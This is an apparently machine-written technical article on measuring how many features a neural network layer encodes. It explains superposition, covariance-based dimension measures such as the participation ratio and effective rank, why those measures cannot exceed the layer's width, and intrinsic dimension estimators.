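# Counting the features in neural network activations when they outnumber the layer's dimensions

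## Activations, features and effective numbers

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour from these numbers. They usually look for features, which are properties of the input that the activations encode, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture shows a dog's snout". The number of features a layer encodes is a basic fact about it, but is hard to measure. A layer can encode more features than it has activations, but the most common statistical measures of dimension can never exceed the number of activations.

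### The linear feature model

Recording a network layer's activations on many inputs gives an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The number of columns, N, is the layer's width. Each row is a point in N-dimensional space, and the rows together form a cloud of points.

The usual model of how the cloud arises comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space. On a given input the feature takes a value, often zero, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

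$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_M w_M = Wf$$

Here M is the number of features, $w_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i$ is its value, and W is the N-by-M matrix whose columns are the directions. A feature may be a very complicated function of the input; only the map from feature values to activations has to be linear. The equation allows M to exceed N, but then the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

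The hypothesis that trained networks fit this model is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues call it non-trivial but find it plausible, partly because linear operations make up most of a network's computation. There is a good deal of evidence for it. Researchers have found single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or grammatical gender, and adding such a direction to the activations often changes the output accordingly.

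The linear representation hypothesis also has clear exceptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list language models that represent the days of the week on a circle, and a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric shells. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The exceptions refute the strong version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version survives, but mostly because it is hard to refute, since anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature.

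Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (linear classifiers fitted to the activations) distinguished white discs from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the discs were relabelled as "my disc" and "your disc", the probes reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

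The number of features, M, depends on the model x = Wf and on what counts as a feature. For example, seven weekdays arranged on a circle could be counted as seven features with overlapping directions or as one two-dimensional feature, and the activations alone do not determine which count to use. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature and tentatively prefer to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron.

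Even if the model holds, M can still exceed N. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that activations represent features linearly from the assumption that a linear readout can recover them. Even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Two features can share one axis if they rarely occur together. Suppose each occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, and the first moves the activation to +1 while the second moves it to −1. A positive activation then indicates the first feature, a negative one indicates the second, and zero indicates neither. But on the one input in 10,000 where both occur, they cancel, so the input appears to have neither.

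This arrangement is an example of superposition, in which a network represents features along overlapping directions and their values can still be recovered. Superposition usually involves more features than dimensions, as it does here. Superposition causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well this scheme recovers the two features. Its decoder reads the positive part of the number as one feature and the negative part as the other. This explains about 99% of each feature's variance when the features occur on 1% of inputs, and none of it when they occur on half. A linear decoder explains exactly half however rare the features are, because both contribute equally to the variance of the number they share. Explaining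 more than half the variance therefore requires both rare features and a nonlinear decoder.

Small networks, at least, learn this arrangement in training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass synthetic features through a narrow layer and then rebuild them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks kept more of them, at first in opposite pairs of this kind. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

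Researchers often conflate superposition with polysemanticity, which it helps to explain. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties, and such neurons are common. Single neurons in language models rarely have a simple description. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, in which a short description captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons.

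If a layer has two neurons with one feature on each axis, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with reading the other, and rotating the axes back separates them perfectly. When features outnumber neurons, no rotation can do this. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the feature values, without reference to how individual neurons respond.

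Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition and rotation. A small network can multiply two quantities a and b by subtracting an approximation of $(a-b)^2/4$ from an approximation of $(a+b)^2/4$. Its neurons then respond to a and b together, although the problem has only two dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) adds two more causes, regularisation during training and redundant coding against noise. How much these causes matter in practice is unknown. The essay on polysemanticity offers no demonstrated case from a real model, and its author suspects that superposition accounts for a substantial fraction of what researchers observe. Still, the number of polysemantic neurons can't be used as a count of features, because in the rotated layer every neuron is polysemantic even though M equals N.

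### Four questions about dimension

The word "dimensionality" can refer to at least four different questions about a layer, and all four have different answers in the following small example. A layer has three neurons and six features, one in each direction along each neuron's axis. On every input, exactly two features are active, chosen at random from different axes. Both have the same value t, which varies between 0 and 1 from input to input.

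| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many directions carry variance? | 3 | The activations spread equally along all three axes |
| How many coordinates describe the data locally? | 1 | Near a typical point, only t can change |
| How many features are active on one input? | 2 | The set-up fixes this number |
| How many features exist in total? | 6 | Each of the three axes holds two |

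One answer can also change without the others. If the two active features vary independently instead of sharing t, the local answer rises to 2 and the other three stay the same. If t always equals 1, the cloud shrinks to twelve isolated points and the local answer drops to 0, while the others again stay the same. All six features remain perfectly readable in every case, because features at opposite ends of an axis are never active together.

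Statisticians already know part of this problem. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) stresses the difference between effective dimensionality, which describes how variance is spread, and intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of coordinates. A solid ellipsoid has an intrinsic dimension of 3 however flat it is, while one of his flattened ellipsoids has an effective dimension of 2.5. Points on a tilted plane have an intrinsic dimension of 2, and their effective dimension falls below 2 when they vary unevenly within the plane. Noise can raise the effective dimension above the intrinsic one because it adds a little variance in every direction. Effective dimension can therefore be higher or lower than intrinsic dimension and does not approximate it. Neither refers to features. The word "capacity" is similarly ambiguous, and Shi and colleagues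 count seven different quantities with that name in work on superposition.

### Hill numbers

Even with the question fixed, directions are hard to count when they differ greatly in size. One may carry half of the variance and another a thousandth of a percent. Ecologists have the same problem with species. A forest with one dominant tree species and ninety-nine rare ones is in some sense less diverse than a forest with a hundred equally common species. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that three popular measures of diversity belong to one family and differ only in how much weight they give to rarer species.

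The family takes as its input a list of shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that sum to one. The Hill number of order q is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0 every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, so $D_0$ is the number of non-zero shares. At q = 2 the formula becomes one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Squaring shrinks small shares proportionally more than large ones, so large shares have more influence on the result. At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.

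All of these are effective numbers, meaning that every order gives n when n categories have equal shares. For unequal shares, a Hill number of 40 means that the list is as diverse, by that order's standard, as 40 equal categories. Entropy is not an effective number. Eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, but raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives 8 and 16. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves a general version of this doubling, called the replication principle, for every order. If m equally large communities have the same profile of shares and no species in common, pooling them multiplies the Hill number by m.

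If ten of 1,000 features split half of the total activation magnitude equally, and the other 990 split the rest equally, each large feature has a share of 0.05 and each small one about 0.0005.

| Order | Formula | Count for the 1,000 features | Name when the shares come from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of non-zero shares | 1,000 | rank |
| 1 | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$ | about 199 | effective rank |
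| 2 | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | about 40 | participation ratio |

For two groups of sizes a and b that each hold half of the total, the formulas reduce to $a + b$, $2\sqrt{ab}$ and $4ab/(a+b)$, so the figures are easy to check. The order-2 count changes very little when rare features are added. If 99,000 small features share the half previously held by 990, the plain count rises to 99,010 and the order-1 count rises tenfold, to about 1,990, but the order-2 count rises only from 39.6 to just under 40. It cannot exceed 40 however many small features share that half, because the ten large ones account for most of the sum of squares.

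The right order depends on the purpose. Order 0 gives full weight to a feature with a vanishing share, so a little noise can inflate the count without limit. Order 2 nearly ignores rare features, which may still matter. Order 1 sits between them. According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), only order 1 both meets the standard axioms and splits into independent within-group and between-group parts. This is a stronger reason to use it for comparing groups of features than for computing a single total.

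### The same formulas on eigenvalues

The two best-known measures of how many directions carry variance are Hill numbers too. They start from the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ (together, the covariance spectrum) give the variance along each of N perpendicular principal directions. Dividing every eigenvalue by their sum turns them into shares. The order-2 number of those shares is the participation ratio:

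$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The order-1 number of the same shares is the effective rank. Following the usage in ecology, Del Giudice labels the effective rank $n_1$ and the participation ratio $n_2$, and compares them on a spectrum of four eigenvalues in the ratio 2, 1, 1, 0. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The count of non-zero eigenvalues is 3, the effective rank is about 2.83 and the participation ratio is about 2.67. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives from Jensen's inequality that the participation ratio cannot exceed the effective rank. The two are equal when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) treats the participation ratio as a softened lower bound on the rank. With n equal eigenvalues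 the ratio equals n, and if one of them shrinks, the ratio falls gradually towards n − 1.

The names of these measures vary between papers. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, and the entropy version has also been called "information dimension" and "effective dimensionality". Two published effective ranks are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

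They must also come from the same kind of object, which matters more for counting features. The formula can be applied to any list of shares. *BenchScope* (2026) applies the order-2 formula to tables of benchmark scores to estimate how many independent things a benchmark measures. One of its tables is 3 by 3,098, so the estimate cannot exceed 3 whatever the scores are. Similarly, an effective number computed from the eigenvalues of activations cannot exceed N. Bereska and colleagues apply the order-1 formula to the shares of total activation magnitude in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Their count can exceed N.

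In the layer with three neurons and six features, the covariance matrix has three equal eigenvalues, so the Hill number of every order is 3. The six features have equal shares of the total magnitude, so applying the same formulas to those shares gives 6.

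## What the covariance spectrum measures and why it stops at the layer width

The participation ratio and the effective rank both reduce the covariance spectrum to one number. Another common summary is the explained-variance threshold, the smallest number of principal directions that together hold a chosen fraction of the variance. With the eigenvalues in descending order, the 90% threshold is the smallest k for which

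$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N} \ge 0.9$$

There is no standard fraction. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which compares a network's activations at two stages of training, gives the thresholds for 90, 95, 99 and 99.9%. An explained-variance curve, which plots the fraction of variance against k, shows every threshold.

### Three measures on one spectrum

These measures can differ by a factor of 100 on the same spectrum. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, one principal direction holds half of the variance, and the other 511 share the rest equally. Each of those 511 directions then holds 0.5/511, or about 0.00098, of the variance.

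The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$\frac{1}{0.5^2 + 511 \times (0.5/511)^2} = 4 \times \frac{511}{512} \approx 3.99$$

The formula for two groups that each hold half of the total variance gives an effective rank of $2\sqrt{1 \times 511} \approx 45.2$. The large direction supplies 50 percentage points of the variance, and each small one supplies slightly less than a tenth of a point. Reaching 90% takes 409 small directions to supply the remaining 40 points, so the count is 410 directions in total.

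We can see what each measure responds to by doubling the number of small directions in the spectrum without changing their combined variance and, separately, by deleting the large direction.

| Measure | Original spectrum | 1,022 small directions | No large direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 4.0 | 511 |
| Effective rank | 45 | 64 | 511 |
| 50% threshold | 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 90% threshold | 410 | 819 | 460 |

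The large direction almost completely determines the participation ratio. If the largest share of the variance is $p_1$, the sum of squares is at least $p_1^2$, so the ratio can't exceed $1/p_1^2$. A direction with half of the variance limits it to 4, and one with a tenth limits it to 100. The effective rank gives small shares more weight, so its limit is looser. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes both measures on embeddings and predicts that they will disagree for this reason when the spectrum has a heavy tail. The threshold count depends mostly on the chosen fraction of variance, and in this spectrum it jumps from 1 to 12 when the fraction rises from 50% to 51%.

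*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* repeats a rule of thumb from neuroscience that the n largest directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance when the participation ratio is n. Here the four largest explain only 50.3%. The rule describes spectra that fall off smoothly, and it fails when a spectrum has a single spike above a long flat tail.

### Proof of the ceiling

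The covariance matrix of the activations is the average of $(x - \mu)(x - \mu)^\top$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. Under the linear feature model x = Wf, the fixed matrix W comes out of the average:

$$\Sigma_x = W \, \Sigma_f \, W^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_f$ is the M-by-M covariance matrix of the feature values. W has N rows, so the product is an N-by-N matrix with N eigenvalues and rank at most N, whatever M is.

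The same limit holds for every measure in this section. An explained-variance threshold counts some of the N principal directions, so it is at most N. For the participation ratio, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\right)^2 \le N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i^2$$

and dividing both sides by the sum of squares shows that the ratio is at most N. The entropy of N shares is at most $\ln N$, so its exponential, the effective rank, is at most N too. Both soft counts equal N only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

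The ceiling applies even to layers that don't fit the linear feature model, such as one that encodes its features in circles or shells, because any list of N numbers has an N-by-N covariance matrix. The number of inputs also limits the count. After the researcher subtracts the mean, P inputs span at most P − 1 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from 100 inputs can't give a count above 99, even if the layer has 4,096 neurons.

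The formula for $\Sigma_x$ also gives a lower bound on the number of features, M, because the rank of $\Sigma_x$ can't exceed M. The participation ratio never exceeds the rank, so a ratio of 40 implies at least 40 features. But this holds only if the activations contain nothing except features. Independent noise of equal variance in 512 neurons, for example, has a participation ratio of 512 even though it contains no features.

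### Different features with the same covariance

The covariance doesn't determine the number of features even when the participation ratio is far below the layer width, such as a ratio of 50 in a layer of 512 neurons.

Take five independent features whose directions lie in one plane and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each direction has length 1 and each feature value has variance 1. The variance along the plane's first axis is the sum of the squared cosines of the five angles:

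$$1 + 0.095 + 0.655 + 0.655 + 0.095 = 2.5$$

The squared sines give the variance along the second axis:

$$0 + 0.905 + 0.345 + 0.345 + 0.905 = 2.5$$

The covariance between the two axes is the sum of the products of cosine and sine, which cancel in pairs and leave zero. Now replace the five features with two independent ones, one on each axis, with variance 2.5 each. The covariance matrix is exactly the same:

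$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The participation ratio is $5^2 / (2 \times 2.5^2) = 2$ in both cases. The effective rank and the 90% threshold are also 2. All three measures still give 2 if the plane lies inside a layer of 512 neurons and the other directions carry no variance, even though five features are far fewer than the layer's width.

The example works for three or more evenly spaced directions and has counterparts in higher dimensions. For M directions of length 1 in N dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the condition $WW^\top = (M/N) I$, where I is the identity matrix. Directions that satisfy it have the smallest possible total squared overlap, $M(M-N)/N$, which is 7.5 for the pentagon. If the features are also independent and have equal variance, the covariance of the activations has N equal eigenvalues. A layer that packed its features with the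 least total overlap would then have the same flat spectrum as a layer with one feature per neuron.

Every covariance matrix is compatible with many numbers of features. If the matrix has rank r, its r principal directions could themselves be the features, with independent values whose variances are the eigenvalues. The covariance alone can therefore never prove that features outnumber dimensions. The same matrix also fits any number M of independent features larger than r. Scaling each principal direction by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the columns of a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by any r-by-M matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 gives a new matrix whose columns are the M feature directions. Independent features of variance 1 along these directions reproduce the original covariance.

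So the covariance sets a minimum number of features, r, but no maximum. Bereska and colleagues assign 2.5 features per neuron to a toy network that represents five features with two neurons. No covariance measure can produce that figure, because it counts at most N features in a layer of N neurons. When the features are rarely active, the pentagon and the perpendicular pair have differently shaped clouds, but detecting the difference requires statistics beyond the covariance.

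### Bias from small samples

The participation ratio is also hard to estimate accurately. A researcher computes it from a limited number of inputs, and the result is usually too low. The reason is easiest to see from an equivalent formula. If x and y are the centred activation vectors of two inputs drawn independently, then

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(x \cdot y)^2\right]}$$

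When all the activation vectors have the same length, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine of the angle between two inputs' vectors. Activations that vary in many directions are nearly perpendicular on average, so the cosines are small and the ratio is high.

The usual calculation averages over all P² pairs of inputs in the sample. P of these pairs match an input with itself, and their cosine is 1. They raise the average squared cosine by about 1/P, which lowers the ratio. A similar error arises when the researcher records only Q neurons from a much larger population, as neuroscientists do. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives the combined effect on the uncorrected ratio $\gamma_{\text{naive}}$, where $\gamma$ is the true ratio:

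$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_{\text{naive}}^{-1}\right] \approx \gamma^{-1} + P^{-1} + Q^{-1}$$

The approximation assumes that P, Q and $\gamma$ are large and that the rows and columns of the full data matrix are centred and have uniform length. If the true ratio is 50, 200 inputs and 100 neurons give 1/50 + 1/200 + 1/100 = 0.035, so the uncorrected estimate is about 29. The bias is larger when some inputs have much longer activation vectors than others, because a few long vectors dominate the averages.

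The paper's correction leaves out the terms in which an input or a neuron is paired with itself. If $\Phi_{i\alpha}$ is the activation of neuron $\alpha$ on input i, define

$$v_{ijlr}^{\alpha\beta} = \Phi_{i\alpha}\,\Phi_{j\alpha}\,\Phi_{l\beta}\,\Phi_{r\beta}$$

The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{\langle v_{iijj}^{\alpha\beta}\rangle - 2\langle v_{iijl}^{\alpha\beta}\rangle + \langle v_{ijlr}^{\alpha\beta}\rangle}{\langle v_{ijij}^{\alpha\beta}\rangle - 2\langle v_{ijjl}^{\alpha\beta}\rangle + \langle v_{ijlr}^{\alpha\beta}\rangle}$$

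Each pair of angle brackets denotes an average in which different letters stand for different inputs or different neurons. The first term of the numerator multiplies the squared lengths of two inputs, and the first term of the denominator is their squared dot product, as in the formula for pairs. The remaining terms subtract the mean. The formula needs at least four inputs, because the last average uses four different ones. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio has a small bias, because dividing two unbiased estimates doesn't generally give an unbiased result. The computation takes as long as the uncorrected one, up to a constant factor.

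Measurement noise needs a separate correction. If the researcher records responses to the same inputs twice, each product can combine factors from both recordings so that independent noise averages out. This correction matters much more for brains than for artificial networks, which usually give the same activations each time they receive the same input.

On noisy synthetic data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. The paper also uses four sets of recordings from the visual areas of mice, macaques and humans. Nobody knows the true dimension of these recordings, so the researchers discarded part of the data and checked how much each estimate changed. The corrected estimate changed least. This shows that it is consistent, which is weaker evidence than recovering a known answer.

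The last test used the language model Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages and 4,096 activations per layer. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, because 48 inputs can't give a ratio above 47. It still rose towards the middle of the network and fell afterwards, which is the correct pattern across layers. Correcting only for the sample of inputs worked as well as the full correction, and correcting only for neurons didn't help.

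The full correction treats the recorded neurons as a sample from an infinite population, so its estimate can exceed the number recorded. That assumption suits a brain region, which contains many unrecorded neurons, but a network layer has exactly N. For a layer, the appropriate correction accounts only for the limited sample of inputs, and the quantity it estimates is still at most N. In the pentagon example, a perfect correction would give 2.

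### Dominant coordinates in language models

Many language models have a few coordinates with enormous values, called massive activations. They typically appear in fixed coordinates and at particular tokens (the words or word fragments the model reads), especially the first. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they are a side effect of using one vector for both intermediate work and the model's answer. In the experiments, models with 160 million and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for the answer. The same kind of outlier appeared inside the new channel, and pressure to make the channel sparse made the outlier larger. The paper takes this as evidence that the outliers have a function, so they will probably appear in future models too.

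One coordinate can distort the whole spectrum. Suppose it reaches 8,000 on one input in a hundred and stays near zero otherwise, which gives it a variance of about 630,000. A thousand other coordinates with a standard deviation of 10 have a combined variance of 100,000, so the first coordinate accounts for about 86% of the total and limits the participation ratio to less than 1.4. A coordinate that always equalled 8,000 would have no effect, because computing the covariance subtracts the mean.

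Measurements fit this calculation. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, collected activations from language models at selected words in ordinary sentences, using the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to. They computed the fraction of principal directions needed to explain shares of the variance from 50% to 95%. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the fraction fell gradually from layer to layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it collapsed in the middle layers, where very few directions explained even 95% of the variance, and rose again in the last layers. The collapse coincided with outlier coordinates. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B.

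Li and Subramani found that linear probes still recovered inflection from the collapsed layers with high accuracy, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, average accuracy stayed near 90–100% at every depth. The features were therefore still readable in directions that held a tiny part of the variance. Steering, which adds a vector to change the inflection, was less effective in the compressed layers, so compression did have some relation to behaviour.

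The choice of tokens can change the result considerably. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that coordinate 788 holds 32% of the variance of the residual stream in Llama-3.1, which would limit the participation ratio to about 10. This outlier occurs at the tokens that carry the text's content and is absent at the control token where the paper measures refusals and judgements. The ratio at the control token is still only 10.2 before standardisation and 14.2 after it, so the outlier does not cause the low dimension there. A ratio pooled over all tokens would have mixed the two effects. The 32% share is also compatible with the gradual decline that Li and Subramani found in Llama, because other directions must still supply most of the variance needed to reach the 90% threshold.

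Standardisation, which divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, is the usual remedy. It works when the dominant direction is a single neuron. In the 512-neuron example, if the dominant direction is one neuron's axis and the small ones are the other axes, standardising makes all the eigenvalues equal and raises the participation ratio from 4 to 512. If the dominant direction instead runs equally through all 512 neurons, every neuron already has the same variance, so standardising only rescales all the activations by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4. Standardising also changes what the ratio measures, because it gives neurons that carry little except noise the same variance as the rest.

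The mean can also act as a dominant direction if a researcher does not subtract it. In the embeddings that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* analyses, the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum and lowers both soft counts.

### Spectra at different widths

Jha and Reagen (2025) took more systematic measurements in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*. They trained Llama-style models from scratch and varied the width of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They tested eight widths at each model size, from one to eight times the length of the model's token vectors, and took the activations from each block's hidden layer. The table gives the smallest, middle and largest widths for two model sizes.

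| Model parameters | Width | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 11 | 112 |
| 70 million | 2,048 | 13 | 338 |
| 70 million | 4,096 | 46 | 975 |
| 250 million | 768 | 20 | 221 |
| 250 million | 3,072 | 29 | 717 |
| 250 million | 6,144 | 80 | 1,777 |

In every row, the effective rank is 10 to 26 times the participation ratio, a gap of the same order as in the 512-neuron example. Both measures are well below the layer width, so the ceiling doesn't directly determine either number. The narrowest layer has 512 dimensions, a participation ratio of 11 and an effective rank of 112. The higher effective rank shows that much of the variance lies outside the strongest directions, so the participation ratio alone would understate how many dimensions the layer uses.

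Jha and Reagen fitted power laws to the growth of each measure. Doubling the width multiplied the effective rank by about 1.8 to 2.1 and the participation ratio by about 1.3 to 1.5. They conclude that wider layers mostly gain low-variance directions, while the number of dominant directions soon stops growing. The claim about dominant directions is uncertain. The participation ratio varied erratically, going from 59 to 23 to 66 at three consecutive widths of the largest model, and the confidence intervals for its growth are wide enough to include growth in proportion to width at all three model sizes.

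The shape of the spectra makes slow growth plausible. Jha and Reagen report that eigenvalues in Llama-style models fall roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, where k is the eigenvalue's position in the ranking and $\alpha$ is between 1.1 and 1.3. With $\alpha = 1.2$, a layer of width 768 has a participation ratio of about 13 and an effective rank of about 62. At width 3,072 these become about 15 and 102. The participation ratio of such a spectrum can't exceed 23 at any width, because the eigenvalues added at the end are too small to matter once squared. The measured counts are higher than these, so the real spectra only roughly follow the power law. Still, uneven variance alone can make a participation ratio level off far below N, however the number of features changes.

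### What covariance measures are useful for

A sudden drop in these measures can reveal that a representation has collapsed. Jha and Reagen trained a 250-million-parameter model that applied normalisation after each block, which is known to be less stable. At the narrowest width, the model trained normally and reached a perplexity of 27.1 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text). At 2.67 and 4 times that width, nearly all the variance moved into one or two directions within the first few thousand training steps, and perplexity ended above 1,400. A researcher monitoring the spectrum could have stopped these runs early. Normalising the weights of the feed-forward blocks prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to about 25.

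A low participation ratio isn't proof of failure. The middle layers of Qwen2.5 concentrate their variance in very few directions, and that model works. Jha and Reagen report a correlation between spectra and performance but say they haven't established its cause. A low ratio is a reason to look for outlier coordinates and check the model's performance.

The explained-variance curve also gives the smallest error that linear compression can achieve. Suppose one linear map reduces each activation vector to k numbers and another rebuilds the vector from them. Projecting onto the k principal directions with the largest eigenvalues gives the smallest average squared error, which equals the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. In the 512-neuron example, keeping 410 directions loses just under 10% of the variance, while keeping four, as the participation ratio might suggest, loses almost half. For the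 pentagon, reducing the two activations to one number loses half of the variance.

This bound applies only to linear maps under squared error. A nonlinear code may need fewer numbers when few features are active at once. Variance is also a poor guide to what a compressed layer must preserve. In the collapsed layers that Li and Subramani measured, a projection that kept 95% of the variance could retain the outlier coordinates and discard the directions that encode whether a noun is plural.

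## Intrinsic dimension and why it does not count features

Principal directions are straight lines, so covariance measures can overstate how many coordinates a curved dataset needs. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane have a variance of 0.5 along each axis, and the axes are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 2. But the angle alone specifies each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

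Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. This doesn't require a covariance matrix, but the estimate still can't meaningfully exceed the layer width. When features are sparse, even a perfect estimate is close to the number of features active at once, however many exist in total.

### The two-nearest-neighbour method

If the data near a point have d dimensions and constant density, the number of neighbours within distance r grows as $r^d$. Doubling r doubles the number on a line and quadruples it on a surface. The number also depends on the density, which is usually unknown. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) present TwoNN, a method that avoids needing the density by using only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances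 from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The distribution of the ratio has a short derivation. Suppose $r_2$ is known. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds m if this neighbour is inside a smaller ball of radius $r_2/m$, which has $m^{-d}$ of the volume. So

$$\Pr(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$$

The density no longer appears. In higher dimensions the two distances become nearly equal:

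| Dimension | Points with a ratio above 2 | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.07 |
| 100 | about 1 in $10^{30}$ | 1.007 |

Taking logarithms gives $-\ln \Pr(\mu > m) = d \ln m$, a straight line through the origin with slope d. TwoNN fits this line in four steps:

1. Compute the ratio $\mu$ for each of the P points.
2. Sort the ratios in ascending order and assign the i-th one the value $F = i/P$, the fraction of ratios that are no larger.
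3. Plot $-\ln(1 - F)$ against $\ln \mu$.
4. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios and fit a line through the origin to the rest. Its slope is the estimate of d.

A maximum-likelihood version skips the plot and divides one by the average of $\ln \mu$.

With 1,000 points on the circle, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.003 away, and the arc is almost straight over that distance. About half the ratios exceed 2, so the slope is $\ln 2/\ln 2 = 1$. If the points filled the disc, a quarter of the ratios would exceed 2 and the slope would be $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$.

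Facco and colleagues tested the method on samples of 2,500 points. It gave a dimension of 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers, it gave 6.05 when they kept every ratio and 22.16 when they discarded the largest 10%.

Two related estimators use more distant neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel averages over several neighbours, and Gride compares, for example, the 32nd with the 64th. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that all three estimators aim at the same quantity, the pointwise dimension:

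$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \Pr(B(x, r))}{\log r}$$

Here $\Pr(B(x,r))$ is the probability that an activation vector is within distance r of x. In a layer of N neurons, the pointwise dimension is at most N at almost every point. Sampling error can push an estimate above N, as it did with the estimate of 22.16 in 20 dimensions, but the excess is not evidence of extra features.

### Dependence on scale and sample size

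Intrinsic dimension is defined at infinitely small distances, but a finite sample has gaps between its points, so the estimate describes the data at the scale of those gaps. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. In larger subsamples the neighbours were closer together, so the noise had more effect and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate is stable, and interpret the stable value as the number of "soft" directions, in which the data vary substantially.

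Stretching the data along one direction lowers the estimated intrinsic dimension. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) added a random brightness offset to each image of a handwritten digit, the same for every pixel of the image. A large offset reduced the estimate from about 13 to about 3, although the images had lost no coordinates. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that with enough stretching, the measured dimension would be 1.

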